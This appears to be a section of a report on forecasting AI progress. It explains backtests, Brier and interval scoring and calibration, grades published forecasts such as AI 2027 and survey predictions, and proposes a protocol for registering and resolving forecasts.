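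The forecasters might reasonably answer that such a surprising result shows the model was wrong, so its 4% deserves little weight, and they list possible faults in it. But in that case, the few runs that happened to match METR's figure may also be a poor guide to what comes next. When the forecasters also required runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later, because uplift in those runs was growing less steeply than in most of the runs that matched only November's figure. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

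### Backtests of simpler forecasts

A backtest applies a method to the data available at some past date and compares the forecast with what happened next. It can at least show which simple methods work over short periods.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of predicting benchmark scores. The one-step methods fitted an S-shaped curve directly to release date or training compute. The two-step methods first predicted general capability with a straight line, then converted it into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve. They measured general capability by either PC-1, the single factor that best explains a model's results across many benchmarks, or the model's Elo rating, which comes from people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers.

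The data covered 38 models and six benchmarks. The team divided the models into four groups by date and used expanding-window cross-validation, as Epoch AI did to compare curves. The table gives the typical error for the best models, in percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Two steps, through Elo | 9.5 | 19.7 |
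| Two steps, through PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

The intermediate step cut the error by a third in the best case, but going from compute through Elo gave the worst result. The ranking is uncertain because few models were the best of their time, and some test periods lasted only two months. The backtest is therefore weak evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead.

For its real forecasts, the team predicted Elo from release date and then benchmark scores from Elo, because outsiders can find both figures for almost every leading model. It predicted that in January 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified's coding problems, while agents with only a simple set-up would solve 54%. It expected agents with the best set-up to reach 90% in March 2026, with a 95% interval of October 2025 to September 2027. For agents with the simple set-up, the predicted date was January 2028, which falls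 outside that interval. The interval accounted for random variation in the sample of models but not for the choice of tools and prompts, which moved the date by 22 months.

The team expected agents to match human experts on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, around December 2026. The interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, with the longer tail on the late side, as in the worked forecast.

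Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low, because most of their data came from before reasoning models. The concern was justified, as Ho and colleagues found that extending their index's trend from the start of September 2024 slightly underestimated the next year's progress. Every model that set a new record after that point was a reasoning model. They had deliberately picked the least favourable date, just before the first reasoning model appeared, so the small error is somewhat reassuring.

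Using a longer history could have made the miss larger. Before its break in spring 2024, the index rose about half as fast as it did afterwards. A forecaster who projected that older rate would have been about 8 ECI points too low after one year. That error is outside the ±5 points that the worked forecast allows for slope error alone, and at the edge of its full range of ±8.

Later data fit the trend that Ho and colleagues projected from late 2025, about 13 ECI points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and the AI Futures Project put the index at 161 a year later, a gain of 11 points. Epoch AI's more recent estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. Both figures lie within the 11 to 16 points a year that the original slope interval implies. A straight line has thus worked well for one year on the public index, but that is weak evidence of how well it will work over the three years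 to October 2028, when drift is likely to cause most of the error.

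## Checking the forecasts against what happened

A forecast published in advance is a stricter test than a backtest, because someone running a backtest already knows what happened and can easily settle on a method that fits. Enough dated predictions about AI have come due since 2022 to expose some common errors, but not enough to show that any forecaster is well calibrated.

### Scoring probabilities and ranges

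The Brier score grades a forecast for a yes-or-no question:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) had given this outcome a probability of 2.3% and subject experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Their Brier scores were 0.95 and 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1.

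A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Suppose someone believes an event is 70% likely and states a probability of *q*. The expected Brier score is 0.7 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.3 × *q*², which is lowest, at 0.21, when *q* is 70%. Exaggerating to 90% or hedging to 50% would raise it to 0.25. A rule that used the absolute difference between *p* and *o* instead of the square would reward overconfidence, because the best strategy would be to claim 100%.

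For ranges, the statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery (2007) describe a proper rule in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. If a range should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, then:

interval score = width of the range + (2/α) × distance of the outcome outside the range

Lower is again better. Each unit outside a 90% range costs 20 points, and each unit outside a 60% range costs 5.

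Cotra's January 2026 forecast for METR's 50% time horizon at the end of the year shows how the scoring works. Her median was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours, which gives a 60% range 1.42 doublings wide. If the horizon turned out to be 24 hours, the score would be 1.42. If it turned out to be 100 hours, which is 1.32 doublings above the range, the score would be 1.42 + 5 × 1.32, or 8.0. A range of 15 to 120 hours would have scored 3.0 in either case. A horizon of 100 hours is plausible, because within weeks Cotra thought her forecast was much too low and guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it.

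### How little a short record proves

A forecaster whose 90% ranges are perfectly calibrated will still miss three or more out of ten about 7% of the time:

1 − (0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ + 45 × 0.1² × 0.9⁸) = 0.07

A good record is even weaker evidence than a bad one. A forecaster whose "90%" ranges contain the outcome only 70% of the time still has a 38% chance of missing two or fewer out of ten. Someone who initially thought a forecaster was equally likely to be calibrated or overconfident to this degree, and then saw two or fewer misses in ten, should be only 71% confident that the forecaster is calibrated.

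These figures assume the ten outcomes are independent, but forecasts of AI progress often depend on one assumed growth rate. If that rate is too low, the forecasts for the capability index, the time horizon and the success rate will probably all be too low. With a correlation of 0.7 between their errors, ten forecasts are equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. In the extreme case, all ten are right or wrong together, and a calibrated forecaster misses all of them 10% of the time, compared with once in ten billion tries if the outcomes were independent.

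Counting hits is even less informative. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has publicly graded 69 of its own predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48% hit rate would show good calibration if the events had been given a 50% chance, but very poor calibration if they had been given 90%. The hit rate also depends on how hard the questions were. As *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains, a forecasting score is informative mainly when compared with other people's scores on the same questions.

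### Forecasts of benchmarks and revenue

The 2022 tournament had 169 participants, and 38 of its 172 questions have now resolved. On four questions about AI, superforecasters had assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. They overestimated progress in some other technologies, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than actually occurred. Across all topics, individuals did no better than an algorithm that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was no clear evidence that the median beat the algorithm. The choice of questions somewhat favored the algorithm, because many concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities.

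A later survey asked 421 people to predict AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their medians with the results:

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
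| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The benchmark forecasts were quite good, although they covered only one year. The respondents were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Even this group underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of the error came from the survey's starting value, which used an outdated OpenAI figure from August 2024. By December, total revenue was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting value. Applying that multiple to the December figure would have given $22 billion, closing about 40% of the gap between the forecast and actual revenue.

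Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three levels rose, so the average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to draw conclusions from, but the 30% forecast shows how one confident mistake can outweigh two forecasts on the right side of 50%.

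Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel have underestimated benchmark progress too. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best 2026 score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14%, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, on problems from the third quarter of 2025. The institute said the 2026 question would therefore resolve at 33% or higher, even if models did worse on later problems.

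The forecast was probably too low, but it is hard to say by how much. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 solved five of the set's 15 problems. If those were a random sample of hard problems, the 95% interval for its true success rate would be about 15% to 58%. Counting the best score on any set also favours lucky results.

The panel's forecast for METR's 80% time horizon looked too low even sooner. In a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the median expert expected the longest horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours and the public expected 3 hours. On May 8, METR added an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

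The experts' median implied one doubling about every seven months, which matches METR's average since 2019. Extrapolating the faster trend since 2023, one doubling every 131 days, would have given 5.8 hours. The same experts expected an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030, although growing from 3.1 to eight hours would take fewer than one and a half doublings, or less than ten months even at the slower rate.

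However, the end-of-year forecast may still be scored as a success, mainly because METR added no later model to its chart based on the old tasks. A resolver who used only that chart would record 3.1 hours, close to the experts' 3.4. But Naam gives Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as 4 hours, which would be above all three medians.

### AI 2027 and the forecasts of a speed-up

The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, made many dated numerical predictions, which its authors have since graded. They calculate a pace for each prediction, where 100% means events are on schedule and 50% means they are moving half as fast. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put the overall pace at about 65%. One clear miss was SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 but the best score at the end of the year was 81%.

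The overall figure depends on how the grader combines the predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, while weighting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the second method gives that topic nearly half the weight. The authors prefer the first method because their main uncertainty is how much capability a given amount of computing power will produce. This reason is sensible, but they were grading their own work and could see both results.

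In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, and used 75% to calculate dates. They had also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, so the two grades are not directly comparable. An event the scenario placed 20 months after publication would take 31 months at a pace of 65% and 27 months at 75%. The scenario gave no range around its dates, so its grade measures speed but not calibration.

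Mowshowitz thinks METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic puts AI research several months ahead of *AI 2027*. This is compatible with a grade of 75%, because the grade covers a wide range of predictions, including some about computing power and public opinion, while METR looked at how fast one laboratory was improving its models.

Ryan Greenblatt later said that his estimates of the speed-up from AI had been too low. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (early April 2026), he guessed that AI made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic 1.6 times as fast but made overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. He thought the overall effect was smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, research also needs computing power for experiments, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress.

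His estimate of the uplift for engineers was at the bottom of the 1.6- to 2.8-fold range that Anthropic's code counts later supported. He was also cautious in converting engineering uplift into AI progress. Kwa's rule of thumb would turn a 1.6-fold uplift for all research labour into a 1.3-fold speed-up in progress.

Greenblatt's April figure could still be right given the later evidence. METR's estimate was for October, covered only Anthropic, and included every cause of faster progress. By METR's figures, AI's own contribution was between 1.2 and 2.1. Greenblatt's figure is at the bottom of that plausible range, and there were six months of progress between the two estimates.

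### What stops a forecast from resolving

A laboratory can withdraw the measure that a forecast was about. The 2025 survey had a fourth question about OpenAI's risk levels, on persuasion, and the median respondent gave a 40% chance that the level would rise. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, so nobody could score the answers. A benchmark can also remain available without anyone running the best models on it. The RE-Bench result of 1.13 came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. METR's old tasks cannot reliably measure the time horizons of the newest models.

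Published results also change. Epoch AI first reported 66.3% as the OSWorld result for 2025 and later revised it to 72.6%. A forecast of 60% to 70% would have been correct under the first figure but not the second.

Outsiders cannot resolve some forecasting questions because the data are secret. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, finds that evidence about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". It adds that recent transparency laws do not focus on indicators of this automation. Companies that choose what to release can leave out results that count against their own forecasts.

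Other forecasts are too vague to score. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt proposes counting the prediction as failed if, at the start of July 2027, AI is obviously unable to automate AI research, remote scientific work, or most remote white-collar jobs. Anthropic gave no probability, so he assumes it was about 50%. His own estimate is 6%.

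If powerful AI does not arrive in time, that would be modest evidence against Anthropic's judgement, because Greenblatt's forecast gave that outcome 1.9 times the probability that Anthropic's did (0.94 / 0.50). If it does arrive in time, that would be strong evidence against Greenblatt's judgement, because Anthropic's forecast gave that outcome about eight times the probability that Greenblatt's did.

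He also worked backwards from early 2027 to find milestones that could settle the question sooner. On a path to powerful AI by March 2027, research engineers would be 1.8 times as fast in March 2026, almost three times as fast in June and five times as fast in September. Even these milestones are hard to check. Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold gain in October. Correcting for the kind of overestimate seen in METR's 2025 trial reduces that to about eightfold or twofold, depending on the method, and only the eightfold figure would meet the September milestone.

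For some questions, a panel decides the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute asks whether most members of its panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. This can produce a clear answer, but predicting how a panel will vote is not quite the same as predicting the event. The institute had to correct an earlier report that blurred this difference, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

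### When a forecast changes the outcome

A laboratory that expects dangerous progress may slow down, which makes the original forecast look wrong. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it had met its acceleration threshold, and soon afterward it postponed pretraining for its next model by two months. If its index would otherwise rise by 27 points a year and the delay carries through to release, the score on a given date will be 4.5 points lower. A forecaster who had correctly judged the pace of research could be wrong for this reason alone.

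Forecasters usually address this by making the forecast conditional, for example on no pause of more than two weeks. If a longer pause occurs, the forecast is void. The AI Futures Project does something similar by assuming that companies go as fast as technically feasible.

Forecasts that apply only if a laboratory does not pause are harder to test, partly because fewer of them resolve and partly because pauses are not random. Suppose a laboratory's index would gain 20 points in a fast year and 10 in a slow one, and the two are equally likely. The laboratory pauses in 80% of fast years and 20% of slow ones. Half of all forecasts are then void, so building a record takes twice as long. Four-fifths of the years without a pause are slow, so the average gain in those years is 12 points. A forecaster who correctly says that the laboratory would gain an average of 15 points a year at full speed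 will therefore seem 3 points too high, on average, in the years that can be checked.

The two statements are answers to different questions. The index will rise by 12 if nobody pauses, but it would rise by 15 if pausing were impossible. The first figure is lower because the absence of a pause is itself a sign of slow progress. Forecasters who assume full speed usually mean the second figure, which no record of years without a pause can test directly.

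It is better to give a probability of a pause and separate forecasts for what happens with and without one. One of those two forecasts will always resolve, and so will the probability. Sarma and colleagues favour conditional questions for another reason. A government can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether its own actions would change that chance, but it could from forecasts for different policies.

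People can disagree as much about whether a forecast's condition has been met as about its outcome. The forum post *AIs will greatly change research engineering within AI* argued that AI able to complete eight-hour engineering tasks would probably not speed up research enough to bring later milestones much closer. It expected METR's 80% horizon to be around three hours when such AI arrived, and Mythos Preview reached that level in May 2026. METR's finding of a doubled pace therefore seems to count against the argument. But a defender could cite Naam's figure of 16 minutes for reliable unaided work at OpenAI to argue that AI able to complete eight-hour tasks does not exist yet.

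### Defining a threefold acceleration

In a 2025 pilot, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried to turn "AI progress speeds up dramatically" into a question with a definite answer. They asked ten superforecasters and eight people with experience of AI or AI forecasting whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would mean growing three times as fast.

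METR defined the growth in effective compute between an older and a newer model as the factor by which developers would have had to increase the older model's computing power to match the newer model using the older algorithms, given about three months to adapt. For example, if the newer model used twice the computing power and its algorithms were twice as efficient, effective compute grew fourfold.

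If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, it grows by *g*⁶ in six years. To grow that much in two years, it has to grow by *g*³ each year. With the ninefold annual growth in Anthropic's example, a threefold acceleration would mean 729-fold annual growth.

This definition fixes the baseline, the deadline and the length of the faster period. The baseline matters a great deal because the industry had already roughly doubled its pace by the start of METR's baseline period for Anthropic. Anthropic's current pace could therefore be nearly four times the industry's earlier rate, although index points are not the same as effective compute and one company is not the whole industry.

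It is hard to decide whether two models perform equally well. Researchers have often compared models by their accuracy at predicting text, but this misses gains from later training, such as reasoning. METR instead imagined a panel of experts comparing the models' economic value through benchmarks and other investigations. A real panel would also have to estimate how far the old algorithms could have gone with more computing power. Costa found no public estimate of training compute for any closed model from 2026 in the audit's sample. The question is much clearer than most, but resolving it would still require confidential data and a good deal of judgement. METR also saw signs that some participants had understood the concepts differently.

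| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

If the experts and superforecasters learned that AI could do month-long research projects, most of the disagreement between the two groups would disappear, almost entirely because the superforecasters would change their minds. Better-than-human scores on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, would make little difference, since many participants already expected them by 2027. If a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts would come to consider a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters would remain much more sceptical.

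METR calls the results only suggestive. With eight experts, the median is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth answers, so one person changing their answer could move it noticeably. On several questions, participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

### A protocol that others can check

Most of these problems have practical remedies if forecasters apply them before the outcome is known. This hypothetical entry is for a forecast made in December 2026 from OpenAI's published success rates:

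| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | What share of two-to-four-hour research tasks will OpenAI's agents complete unaided in March 2027? |
| Frozen data | A saved copy of the March to October 2026 figures |
| Registered method | The odds of success keep growing at the March to October rate |
| Forecast | 64%, with a 90% range of 50% to 77% |
| Resolver | A named outside evaluator, who rechecks 200 sessions |
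| Value that counts | The first figure calculated with the November 2026 method |
| If OpenAI pauses for more than two weeks | A separate forecast applies |

Freezing the data lets a checker distinguish a bad method from a bad starting point, such as the outdated revenue figure in the 2025 survey. Registering the method stops the forecaster from choosing a break date or a rule for handling cheating after seeing the results. The forecaster should also register a simple trend as a comparison, because the individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament did not beat one.

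The resolver needs access to the laboratory's records and a rule for what to do if a measure disappears. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and the same reasoning applies to resolvers. For questions that require judgement, resolvers could follow the example of *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades the predictions in a well-known 2024 essay and states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict.

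Questions should resolve within about three months, because frequent rounds build a record faster than long lists of questions. If the errors within a round have a correlation of 0.3, 20 questions provide about as much evidence as three independent ones, and 40 provide barely more. Eight rounds of 20 questions would provide as much evidence as about 24 independent questions if the rounds were independent of each other, but that assumption is optimistic when all the rounds follow the same trend.

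A good short-range record does not guarantee good long-range forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's views about long-term risks. Over several years, most of the error in a forecast can come from changes in the pace of progress, which three-month questions barely test. Forecasters should also register some questions for one and three years ahead, although a record on these will take longer to build.

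Laboratories could include their confidential forecasts in these checks by sealing them. A laboratory writes a forecast in a file, adds a long random string so that nobody can guess the contents, and publishes a hash, which is a short code calculated from the file. When the laboratory releases the file a year later, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the forecast is unchanged. The laboratory also has to publish the number of sealed forecasts and their opening dates in advance. Otherwise, it could seal 20 forecasts and open only the three that came true.

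If even old figures are too sensitive to release, an outside evaluator could hold the forecasts and publish only their scores. Anthropic has already shown METR its forecasts for a future model's metrics. If METR kept a dated copy and later saw the results, it could publish the average interval score and the share of outcomes that fell within the forecast ranges without disclosing any benchmark results.
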